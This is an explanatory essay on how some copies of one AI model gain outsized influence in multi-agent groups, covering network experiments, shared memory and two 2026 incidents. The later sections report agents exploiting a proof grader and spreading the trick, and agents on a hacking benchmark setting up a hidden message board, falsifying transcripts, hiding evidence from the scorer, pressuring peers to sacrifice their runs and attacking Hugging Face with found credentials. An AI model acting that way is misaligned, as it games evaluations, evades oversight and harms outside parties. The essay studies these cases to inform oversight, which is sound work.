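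Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured an agent's prominence by how much communication it sent relative to how much it received. Explainers and proponents generally became more prominent than verifiers and opponents. The same pattern appeared when all agents ran on a GPT model. It also generally persisted when the typically less prominent role had the stronger model, so the role instructions outweighed the difference in ability.

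However, the experimenters had helped the leading role in two ways. The software that chose which agents would meet was more likely to pick a role the more communication that role had already attracted. The experimenters also instructed receiving agents to consider how persuasive and confident a pitch was, which probably favours an explainer over a verifier. Receiving agents could also see the sender's role and model.

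Once the software had picked a role, it chose an agent within that role at random, so an individual agent's popularity had no effect on how often the software selected it. The experiment is therefore informative about different roles, but much less so about whether one of several copies in the same role would become more influential than the others. Zhang and Krishnamurthy do report that a few agents had far more links than the rest, but they compare this with a random network that doesn't grow. In a growing network, older agents would have more links even without preferential attachment.

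A rerun of the urn could easily reverse the winner. In their model, however, Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that if the feedback is weak enough, each role's share of the communication approaches a single value whatever happened in the early steps. The same role should therefore come out ahead every time. A predictable advantage is easier for a supervisor to deal with than luck, because a few test runs can reveal which role will lead.

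Zhang and Krishnamurthy also held some finished networks fixed and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds. Correct answers became more common when the prominent agents were the more reliable ones, and false claims became more common when they were not. Reducing the explainers' communication with verifiers modestly improved accuracy when explainers were the less reliable role. Weakening the prominent role's advantage made answers worse when that role was reliable.

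A copy can also become central because it has information that others need. For example, one copy may have read the only log file that records a fault, which gives every other copy working on the fault a reason to ask it. This inequality can help the group, since a better-informed copy should have more influence. But the copy may keep that influence after the group moves on to a question it knows no more about than the others do.

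A larger budget can also give a copy more influence. If one copy is allowed to write ten times as much as the others, its messages take up more of every reader's limited context. A copy that can keep running after the others have stopped can answer late questions and write the final summary. None of these four studies varied the agents' budgets to measure the effect.

Search can also create a head start. If a shared memory returns only the five highest-ranked notes and ranks them partly by past use, notes that have been used are more likely to be used again, as in the urn model. This feedback may even be stronger than proportional, because no copy reads the note ranked sixth.

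### When copies all choose the same collector

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to starting with equal copies. It split data equally among 2 to 100 agents running on one model and assigned them no roles. The agents had to combine their data to solve a task. Depending on the version of the test, they could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or use shared files.

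One task was to find the largest number in the combined data. In one example, 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents formed a star-shaped network, sending nearly all their messages to Agent 0, which collected the results. Agent 0 had no more data than the others, and nobody had appointed it.

This suits the task, since each agent only has to report one number. On a harder task, sorting all the data, nearly every agent exchanged messages with every other, but some sent far more than others. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that when leaders emerged on the hardest type of task, they made the results worse, because the leader could not process all the material it received. They give no figures for groups with and without a leader, so the size of the effect is unclear. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell from 62% on the easiest type of task to 12% on the hardest, but many problems besides leadership contributed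 to that drop. Agents often submitted an answer too early or made mistakes in the final calculation.

The copies may have chosen Agent 0 without coordinating. If each one used the same list of agents to decide who should collect the results, all of them could have separately picked the first name. The prompts also contained hints about the structure of the task, which may have suggested that one agent should act as collector. Because the copies share weights, 19 agents can make the same choice out of the same habit, which can look like coordination or like agents influencing one another.

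Shuffling the names would help separate these explanations. If each copy saw the other agents under different names and in a different order, a shared habit of choosing the first name would spread the messages over many agents. If the messages still converged on one agent, the copies would have to be responding to something that agent or the others had written.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, operates on a much larger scale, but even very unequal attention there would be weak evidence that copies of one model become unequal by themselves. Its agents have different owners, run on different models and follow different instructions. They have no common goal, and a human owner can tell an agent what to post. An account that attracts a lot of attention may have a better model or an owner who promotes it.

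### What the agents chose and what the experimenters built in

In each of the four experiments, the agents made some of the decisions that led to unequal positions, and the experimenters had already made others.

| Study | Decided by the agents | Built in by the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Papachristou and Yuan | Which agent to link to | Arrival one at a time, and a view of everyone's existing links |
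| Venkatesh and Cui | Which claims to revise, contradict or merge | The communication layout, including one based on reputation |
| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | Whether to accept a partner, and how much to communicate | Different roles, and more opportunities for prominent roles |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Whom to contact and what to share | Numbered agents, and hints about the structure of the task |

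Reasonable evidence therefore supports the claim that copies end up with unequal connections, at least in groups where some copies have a different role, an earlier start or a more conspicuous name. The evidence is much weaker for copies that differ in none of these ways, and weaker still for unequal influence, because most of these measurements count links, messages or claims. Zhang and Krishnamurthy tracked how answers changed, but the groups they compared differed in how reliable the prominent agents were, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being well connected.

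A more decisive experiment would start many identical copies at the same moment, give them equal evidence and budgets, shuffle their names and let them choose whom to read. The experimenters would repeat the run many times, changing one copy's starting evidence in some runs to measure its influence weight. If a different copy became influential each time, the likely cause would be luck and feedback. If the same copy did each time, the copies would not have been equal, and the experimenters could look for the difference they had missed.

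## How much well-connected copies can steer the group

A hub's influence is easiest to see when the hub is wrong, and the group either follows it into the error or reaches the right answer anyway. The second result means the hub's links made little difference. Liu and colleagues ran this test on copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The copies shared weights and differed only in their knowledge, role and position in the network.

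### A wrong copy at the hub

The first task, HiddenBench, consists of puzzles that no copy can solve alone. In one puzzle, a research team must choose one of three shelters after a chemical spill. Every copy knows that Maple Lodge is on the official list of safe sites. One copy also knows that the road to Maple Lodge has washed out, another that a toxic cloud is drifting towards Pine Retreat, and a third that Cedar Station has a working radio. The facts that every copy knows favour Maple Lodge, and the group must pool its private clues to see that Cedar Station is the right choice.

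Liu and colleagues say each copy holds a different clue, but their worked example has three clues for four copies, so one copy gets none. If the software dealt out this puzzle the same way in the largest groups, which had 24 copies, 21 copies would depend entirely on what others told them.

The software made the hub repeat one of the wrong options in every round and never showed it the other copies' messages. The other copies gave a first answer and then discussed the puzzle for several rounds. Which messages they read depended on the attention width β from Liu and colleagues' formula. The hub's messages started with about 6.7 times the exposure of any other copy's. At β = 0.1, the software raised this ratio to the tenth power, which gave the hub practically all the attention, so the others read only its messages. At β = 10, they read messages from nearly every copy.

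Widening attention in this way raised the share of puzzles the group solved by 64 percentage points, according to the paper's main text. An appendix table shows a 72-point rise for groups of 24, from 5% to 77%. Under narrow attention, groups of 8, 16 and 24 did about equally badly, so extra members did not dilute the hub's influence.

The second task adapted the party game Werewolf. One of 16 players was secretly the werewolf, and each of the other 15 held a true clue about someone's alibi. Together, the clues identified the werewolf. Liu and colleagues put the werewolf at the hub, where it accused an innocent player. In this setup, wider attention raised the group's success rate by 61 points according to the main text and 59 according to the appendix.

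They also ran both tasks without the wrong source, letting the hub answer freely in HiddenBench and dropping the false accusation in Werewolf. The table shows how often the group was right.

| Test | Wrong hub, narrow attention | Wrong hub, wide attention | No wrong hub, narrow attention | No wrong hub, wide attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 copies | 8% | 73% | 58% | 72% |
| Werewolf, 6 copies | 0% | 87% | 71% | 91% |
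| Werewolf, 16 copies | 0% | 59% | 16% | 59% |

In HiddenBench, the collapse required both a wrong hub and narrow attention. The wrong hub did no damage when the copies could read everyone, and narrow attention alone did only modest damage. In the larger Werewolf games, however, dropping the false accusation raised success only from 0% to 16%, so most of the gain from wider attention must have come from seeing the alibis. The hub there did more harm by crowding out other copies' information than by spreading a falsehood.

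### How much of this was the software's doing

The software selected which sources each copy read, using a rule that favours central sources (those with influential readers), such as the hub, and it printed a weight next to each message. In a separate test, 12 copies of the even smaller Qwen2.5-3B estimated a number with a wrong leader at the centre. Under narrow attention, the group's answer was off by about 42. When the rule ignored centrality, the error fell to 5.5, about the same as under wide attention. The herding therefore came from the filter, and it is unclear whether copies that choose their own reading would filter in the same way.

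The hub in the experiments was also unusually stubborn. In the earlier ten-copy star, the mistaken hub moved the group's estimate only from 50 to 60 because it also listened to the others. If it had ignored them, repeated averaging would have brought all ten copies to 78. An ordinary copy that shares the group's goal would presumably read the replies and might change its mind, so the experiments are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

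They do give some evidence that language models incorporate the messages they receive roughly as the averaging formula predicts. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, an average of the copies' starting estimates weighted by the formula explained 74% of the variation in the groups' final answers, compared with 28% for a plain average. So a group's answer depended on whose messages the software passed on, and the copies did not correct for having heard mostly from one source.

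HiddenBench groups running on Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same way, solving 2% of puzzles under narrow attention with a wrong hub. But wide attention raised this only to 27%. Without a wrong hub, wide attention lowered the Llama groups' success from 55% to 33%. A weak model may have trouble combining several messages at once, and so may do better when it reads fewer.

A hub can also steer a group towards better results. In another test, each agent had to choose a colour different from those of its neighbours in the network. Two agents ran on the 7B model and the rest on a weaker 1.5B model. In groups of 16, about 9 neighbouring pairs ended up with the same colour when the stronger agents sat at the hubs, compared with 15 when they sat at the edge. These groups mixed two models, so the agents were not strictly copies, but the result means an operator who removed every hub could lose this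 benefit.

### Agreeing on a word

One copy was enough to make a HiddenBench group fail because its messages reached every other copy. In a network of thousands, even the best-connected copy is linked to only a small part of the group, so it may take many well-connected copies to change the outcome. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint et al., 2026) measured how many it takes in a simple exercise called the naming game.

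Two agents meet, and each proposes one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain points; otherwise, both lose points. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including the words both agents proposed. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population, but most populations still settle on one word.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied this game with populations of language models in 2025. They found that shared conventions emerged from pairwise meetings, sometimes with a collective bias that the agents did not have individually. They also added committed agents, which always promote one option. The critical mass, or smallest fraction of committed agents that can overturn the group's convention, ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model. Experiments with human groups have measured a critical mass of 25%.

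A follow-up study by Flint and colleagues, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), appeared in PNAS in 2026. According to Passaro and colleagues, it found that the strength and form of the collective bias change with population size, in ways that differ between models. In both studies any agent could meet any other, so there were no hubs.

In the follow-up study, Flint and colleagues also made much larger simulations practical by replacing the model with a table. They described each possible memory to the model and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different memories, so its table needs 1,365 entries. The behaviour of these tables, or policies, closely matched that of live models.

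Passaro and colleagues reused the policies of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Every agent in a simulation followed the same policy, so the simulation is a reasonable stand-in for a population of copies that differ only in recent experience. The team tested 11 pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short", on four kinds of network.

| Network | Links per agent (10,000 agents) |
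|---|---|
| Fully connected | Every agent can meet every other |
| Unequal | From 4 to 100, with an average of 8.6 |
| Nearly equal | At least 4, with an average of 4.8 |
| Regular | Exactly 4 |

### Where the committed agents sit

Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word, then replaced some of them with agents committed to the other word. Critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that flipped the population in at least half of the runs. The researchers placed the committed agents at the best-connected positions, at the worst-connected ones or at random. The table gives the median critical mass over all models and words.

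| Position of the committed agents | Unequal network | Nearly equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Worst-connected | 35% | 15% |

On the unequal network, about 260 committed agents at the hubs can have the same effect as 1,600 at random positions or nearly 3,500 at the edge. This ranking was the same for every model and word, apart from ties, but the size of the gap varied.

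Hubs seem to get this advantage by taking part in more conversations. The simulation chose a link at random for each meeting, so an agent with ten times as many links had ten times as many meetings. By a rough calculation from the paper's degree figures, the best-connected 2.6% of agents in the unequal network fill about 16% of the places in meetings. So would a random 16% of agents or the worst-connected 35%. On the nearly equal network, all three medians work out at about 13% of the places. Committed agents therefore appear to need a certain share of the group's conversations, and fewer hubs than ordinary agents are enough to reach it.

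This agrees with the averaging model, in which every link adds the same amount of influence when agents split their attention equally. It also explains why one hub was enough in Liu and colleagues' study but would not be enough in the unequal network, where the largest hub takes up only about 0.1% of the places in meetings. A few hundred hubs would have to push for the same alternative to overturn a typical convention.

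The same calculation points to a weakness in applying the results to real systems, because the simulated hubs always had time to message every contact. A working copy with a hundred contacts may be too busy to exchange messages with each of them as often as a copy with four contacts does, which would reduce its advantage. But a copy that can reach a hundred others with one message doesn't have this problem.

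Hubs also settle on a word somewhat earlier than other agents, again because they meet more partners. In the unequal network, agents with at least 36 links had on average 12.6 times as many meetings as agents with four or five, but in a typical case the poorly connected agents took only about one and a half times as long to coordinate equally well. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's partners before each meeting, this barely changed the hubs' lead once coordination was fairly good, so the lead did not depend on having fixed neighbours. Early on, a hub sometimes settled later than other agents, because it met many partners who used conflicting words.

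Although the hubs settled first, they rarely decided the outcome. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network, with or without hubs. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "he" won 95% of runs in the regular network of 10,000 agents, while "she" won every run when all agents could meet. A hub that follows the same policy as everyone else mostly leads the group to the outcome it would have reached anyway, but a hub becomes dangerous when something makes it differ from the rest.

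### Where the pattern breaks down

Llama differed from the other models in several ways. Some of its conventions were so fragile that the committed agents' position hardly mattered. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to replace the word that Llama populations favoured less. Two other conventions collapsed without any committed agents. For the pair "young" and "old", large Llama populations never agreed on a word when everyone could meet. They always agreed on the regular and nearly equal networks, but populations of 5,000 or more never agreed on the network with large hubs.

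At the other extreme, in seven cases with committed agents at the worst-connected positions, the convention was overturned only once every agent in the population was committed. Results therefore vary widely around medians such as 3% and 35%, and anyone who wanted a safety margin for a particular system would have to measure it for that model and that question.

Networks without hubs were not always safer. When the committed agents sat at random positions, a minority of 13% was enough to overturn Phi-4's preferred word on the regular network, compared with 21% on the unequal network and 29% when everyone could meet. GPT-4o showed the same order with smaller differences, while the order was reversed for Llama's preferred words. Removing hubs means a targeted attack needs more committed agents, but if the remaining network is sparse, a random attack can need fewer.

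### Can an observer forecast the outcome from the network?

A supervisor might want to predict a group's behaviour from a map of its links. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested whether this is possible in networks of 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B, another small open model. Each copy saw a political post and how many of its contacts supported it, then decided whether to share the post. A few randomly chosen copies shared the post at the start, and the rest decided as it spread.

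Network structure alone predicted poorly how far a post would spread. On networks built by preferential attachment, one post reached half of the copies when about 6% started as sharers, while a post on another topic needed about 15%. On a sparse network without large hubs, a post about gun rights spread from under 2% of the copies to 73%, whereas the reach of the other three posts grew only gradually with the number of starting sharers. The difference came from how copies with few contacts responded. A copy with one sharer among three contacts shared the gun-rights post 82% of the time, but shared each of the others at most 23% of the time.

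Baumann and Starnini measured these responses by asking a single copy the same question 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number of sharers among them. They then simulated the network with the resulting probabilities. The simulations closely matched how posts spread in the real groups of copies, including the point at which most posts began to spread widely.

In this setting, well-connected copies (hubs) responded to a smaller fraction of their contacts than ordinary copies did. A copy with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had shared, while a copy with 152 contacts needed only about 10%. Hubs still needed more sharers in absolute terms (12 to 18, compared with 6 or 7). On the networks with large hubs, forecasts that used an average response for every copy were wrong by 17 to 38% of the population, on average.

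The forecasts' success is less surprising given that the copies had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. The measurements therefore covered everything that could affect their decisions. Even so, measuring the responses took about two million queries per post. Copies that remember earlier exchanges and read each other's arguments would be much harder to measure. The study also used only one model and one prompt. Baumann and Starnini suggest that their method could predict what happens when the first sharers are hubs, but they did not test this.

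In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) tested different models on the same networks. Groups of 100 agents, split evenly at the start, debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Llama 3.2 3B agents mostly drifted towards agreeing that it does, unless the network linked only agents who already held the same view. Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions on any network. When each agent could see how its neighbours' opinions were distributed, the Gemma groups began to shift too, provided that agents had enough contact with the other side.

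The starting balance of opinion also matters. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that conformity to an initial majority can override a group's own preference even when every agent can see all the others. An observer with a map of the links can work out where pressure would take the least effort, but also needs to know the model, the question and the starting opinions to judge whether the group would give way.

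### From puzzles and word choice to real work

None of these experiments resembles a month-long programming project or a search for a proof. The effect also weakened when Liu and colleagues tested tasks that don't depend on pooling clues. In a debate task, eight copies answered a hard multiple-choice question on their own before reading each other's answers. With a wrong copy at the hub, wider attention raised accuracy only from 30% to 37%. Each copy had its own answer to fall back on, and the hub received only a small share of the others' attention. In a game about sharing a fish stock, every group succeeded under every condition, so the test could not reveal any effect of position.

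The test closest to real work compared teams of programming agents that had a stronger agent at the hub with teams that had that agent at the edge. Position made no consistent difference, since the better arrangement changed from one repetition to the next. This may be because the work consisted of separate pieces with separate scores. The test varied where the most capable agent sat, not whether the hub was right, so it does not settle whether a mistaken hub could mislead a programming team.

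Together, the results suggest that a hub matters most when copies need information they do not have and cannot check what they receive. Part of this should apply to any model, however capable, because no copy can use a clue that never enters its context. But a capable copy may notice that something is missing and look for it. Copies in the HiddenBench groups could not, because the software decided what they saw, but an agent doing real work can often search the message board, open the original file or run a test.

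Some parts of real work are much closer to the naming game. Copies working on one program have to agree on names, file formats, and what a vague instruction means. Often several answers would work, as long as all the copies use the same one. The group can't run a test to find out whether it picked the wrong one, so a few persistent and well-connected copies could plausibly decide such questions. That might be harmless for a file format, but more serious if the question were whether the group's instructions permit some action.

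The inference is weaker for questions with checkable answers. If a hub announces that a function works, but another copy runs it and gets an error, that copy has better evidence than any number of repeated messages. Agents in the naming game can't make a check like this, because they remember only which words they and their partners used. HiddenBench questions have right answers, but the decisive evidence is other copies' reports, which nobody can verify.

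Researchers could test whether these results carry over to real work by giving the same false claim to the best-connected copy in some runs and to an ordinary copy in others, using groups of current models that choose what they read. If both kinds of run failed equally often, being well connected would not have added any influence on that task, which would be evidence against applying the results to real work. It would also be evidence against doing so if a poorly connected copy could reliably get the group to reject the claim by posting a failed test, however many hubs had endorsed it. None of the experiments described here included either comparison.

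## Shared memory and the July 2026 message board

A shared memory can make influence unequal even when every copy is free to read everything in it. A large job soon produces more notes than fit into one context, so each copy reads a small selection, and a copy's influence depends on how many of those selections include its notes. Early notes have an advantage, like the first plan on an empty message board. A summary has a larger advantage, because a new copy that can read either 300 notes or a one-page overview will probably read the overview. The copy that writes the overview therefore decides which notes go unread. Search also affects which notes get read, and a note may reach the top of the results just because it contains the words that other copies later search for.

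These advantages can outlast the copy itself. It stops sending messages when its run ends, but its notes stay in the shared memory.

Shared notes also have benefits. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of scientists, who share partial results, look into failed attempts and build on each other's ideas. Notes save later copies from repeating earlier work, but this also means that a mistake in the notes can survive for a long time.

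### One false entry, step by step

Suppose 100 copies are looking for the cause of a crash in a large program, and the fault is in the payment module. They keep notes in a shared folder and search it before starting anything new.

1. Copy K tests the payment module once, sees no crash and writes "payment module probably fine, one test". It hasn't noticed that it tested an old version of the program. K's run ends an hour later.
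2. Copy L searches for notes on the payment module and finds K's. Repeating the test would take 40 minutes, so L looks elsewhere.
3. Copy M condenses 300 notes into a one-page overview for new copies. The payment module now appears in a list headed "ruled out", without "probably" or "one test".
4. New copies start from the overview and write notes such as "since the payment module is ruled out, the fault must be in the database". A search for the payment module now returns several notes that agree, and K's original is no longer near the top.
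5. Copy P sees a crash that seems to start in the payment module. It has one observation against an overview and a page of search results, so it decides that it must have misread the error message.

Every copy behaved fairly reasonably, and K stated its doubts. The claim still became more certain at each step, although nobody collected new evidence after the first test. P can't tell whether several copies tested the module or repeated one result.

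The claim may go unchecked even if many copies read it. If 40 copies read it and each independently has a 2% chance of repeating the test, there is a 45% chance that none of them does. But copies of one model probably have similar habits, so if the model tends not to retest things marked "ruled out", adding more readers may not help.

The averaging models show that copies that have run their own tests can resist a false entry in shared memory much better than copies that know only what the notes contain. In these models, the entry acts like an agent that never changes its view. Suppose all the copies start with the same correct estimate, and in every round each gives 10% of its weight to the false entry and the rest to the other copies. After 20 rounds the copies have moved 88% of the way to the false claim, and they eventually accept it completely. If each copy instead gives half its weight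 in every round to its own starting estimate (an openness of 0.5) and splits the other half as before, the copies never move more than about 9% of the way.

If another copy repeats K's test properly and posts the result, the overview and the notes that build on it will still list the module as ruled out. Copies that have already read the overview won't see the correction unless they search again. Somebody has to correct the overview and find every conclusion that depended on the original test, which is difficult if the notes don't record their sources.

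### Reading a note and training on it

Reading K's note doesn't change the model's weights, so if an operator deletes the note and everything derived from it, the next copy starts without the error. The operator can also use a log of what each copy opened to find which copies read the note.

Training is a more permanent way to spread what copies have learned. Developers collect transcripts of what each copy did and wrote, then adjust the weights so that future copies tend to produce similar work. They can't remove an error learned this way by deleting a memory entry. Every copy of the new version starts with the error, so no copy without it remains to object. Developers can return to the old weights, but they lose everything else the model learned in that round of training.

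Training can also create unequal influence. If developers keep only the transcripts of runs that scored highly, a few successful copies can shape all later ones. A run that got its score by cheating would count as a success unless somebody noticed the cheating.

### A library of accepted proofs

A false entry spread among AI agents in a Google DeepMind experiment meant to study collaboration. According to the technology site tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues released the case study on September 3, 2026. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the setup. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical statements to prove. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for all the agents to study.

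After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw that made the grader accept trivial statements as proofs, and the library listed its submissions as solved problems. Other agents looking for useful techniques found these entries, worked out the trick and wrote it into their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

The system prompt forbade cheating and threatened to give cheaters no credit. In a passage skybrian quotes from *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, one agent called this threat a bluff because it had seen other agents' false proofs in the library. The accepted entries therefore spread the belief that the threat was a bluff, as well as a method of cheating.

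Clark (2026) gives the final breakdown in *Import AI 472*. Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and five more used it after first holding back. Another 24 objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints. The other 62 never noticed, because they were still working on hard proofs when the problems ran out.

Among the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, objectors outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. The cheats still determined the outcome because each problem closed permanently after the first accepted solution, and agents had no way to dispute or remove an entry in the library. The complaints went to an address that nobody was monitoring.

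The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs. The researchers did not compare these groups with similar groups that could not see accepted cheats, so it is unclear how much the library itself increased cheating. Honest agents were also losing a race, and Clark reports that some started cheating after others repeatedly beat them with far less effort. The library also made the cheating visible. One objector discovered the fraud by examining the accepted proofs after another agent asked about them.

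### How the July board began

Agents can also create a shared record that their operator never intended. Clark describes a case from mid-June 2026 in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to look things up on the web, and they used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results.

In a later, more serious case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI to reconstruct what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

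OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and the agents that looked for another way to pass were mostly those with impossible tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was nearly a collective of copies.

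One agent, later known as PHASEONE10841, realised that agents could leave messages for each other in an internal software store, and asked for help with its impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the exchange doesn't seem to have recognised its own influence. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

The founder also began its message with "zz", a convention that nearly all later agents followed. The usual tool for reading the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put the message near the top. Wijk and colleagues suspect the founder took the idea from the name of another item it had happened to see.

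No agent could read everything on the board. By the evening of July 9 the list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, or roughly 3.5 million tokens at about four characters per token, which is probably more than any agent could hold in its context. Fragments of files made up most of the list, but agents also wrote about 63,000 ordinary messages over the whole period.

Being first did not guarantee influence. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but it attracted far less activity. Because the list was crowded, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created a mailbox that others did use. Other agents then copied the working mailboxes they saw.

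Similarly, at least three agents seem to have falsified parts of their own transcripts before the agent whose method spread. That method came with ready-to-use code and instructions, which may be why others adopted it. The investigators also consider it possible that their timestamps are wrong. Eventually about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified passages, all apparently small tests.

### A mistaken belief about the scorer

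Within hours, agents on the board knew how to work out the flag for any task without solving it. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI's setup did not include this check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

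This false belief shaped most of what the group did. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen their flag, because they thought the scorer would find it in the transcript. From the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face, more than half of the board's activity went into projects to make a flag look legitimate or hide that an agent had seen it.

This case clearly resembles K's note, but the belief may not have come from the board. Agents were told in the task instructions that they would fail if they used another method, and they also read a paper about ExploitGym that described such a check, so many copies could have reached the same wrong conclusion separately. The belief did spread through the board at least once, when the founder told a newly arrived agent that the scorer was strict. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the belief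 first appears in each agent's transcript before or after that agent opened the board.

No agent could easily test the belief, because scoring began only after an agent finished its run. Claims that agents could test did not last as long. The agents' working environments occasionally crashed and restarted, and one agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come. Other agents quickly rejected the prediction when it failed. A theory that memory errors caused the restarts also lost support once enough agents reported restarts without heavy memory use. This fits the pattern in the HiddenBench experiments, where a wrong source did the most damage when the others could not check it.

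### How coordinators arose

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes and decided that the newcomer could take over the research because it could run longer. OpenAI redacted part of the newcomer's name, so it is called the successor here.

The successor wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11. With hundreds of agents on the board, an equal share would have been less than 1%.

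Agents that accepted the successor's assignments often passed parts of the work on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 50%.

Nobody had appointed the successor, but it had a large budget and inherited notes, it often assigned work, and the other agents tended to comply. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions.

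Counting assignments could exaggerate the successor's influence, because many agents were already working on the same problems. The effort to learn how the scorer worked is better evidence. Agents ran a burst of experiments on the morning of July 9, then largely stopped until the successor made the work a priority and put a series of agents in charge. One of the later experiments revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Other assignments achieved little. For example, the agent in charge of studying the restarts made no significant progress.

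Agents also divided the work by naming an "owner" for shared files, and they posted "hold" or "veto" to stop an action. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

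These orders depended on names that anyone could use. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. One of that day's coordinators then began signing its messages cryptographically, so that others could verify who had told them to stop or proceed. At least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

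Some of the group's experiments could destroy the run of the agent that performed them. The successor often put a long-running agent in charge of recruiting volunteers, and the recruiter looked for agents with little budget left. In an early case not involving the successor, one agent urged another to try an action that might crash it permanently. The volunteer announced the test and never posted again, and the other agents warned against repeating it.

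Agents recruiting others for experiments could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted in its reasoning that the step was irreversible and that it did not want to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it took part.

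Another agent still had a very large budget when others told it to sacrifice its run. It objected that it would lose its own chance, then agreed because its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

In both cases the argument relied on the false belief about the scorer. If OpenAI never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, a poisoned agent could still have passed. The recruiters asked agents to give up something valuable on the grounds that it was worthless, and neither side knew that the claim was false.

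The agent that first suggested experimenting on the scorer prepared a test in its own run that might have interfered with its score. But it removed the test minutes before submitting because it decided that the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk.

### From one request to 700 agents

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. The founder noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain clues and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The table lists the main steps, with times reconstructed by the investigators.

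| Time (UTC) | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 9, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 (the founder) | Asks the board for Hugging Face credentials |
| July 10, about 09:40 | 38148c | Finds working credentials and posts them |
| July 11, about 04:40 | 38148c | Gains access to files on a Hugging Face server |
| Soon afterwards | CURRENT | Repeats the result and posts it |
| Soon afterwards | MARB051 | Drops its earlier project, posts an alert and sets up a place to organise the attack |
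| July 11, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Gains much deeper access and becomes a leading coordinator |

Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes" of work.

The successor sent some assignments but did not lead the attack, so within two days leadership had moved to other agents, including some that had made the latest breakthroughs. This evidence suggests that influence was unequal at any given moment but shifted among agents over time.

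A few posts clearly came before a huge change in what the group was doing, but it is less clear that the agents that wrote them persuaded the rest. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents saw an opportunity on the board and joined without needing an order. Another agent might also have made the same discoveries a little later.

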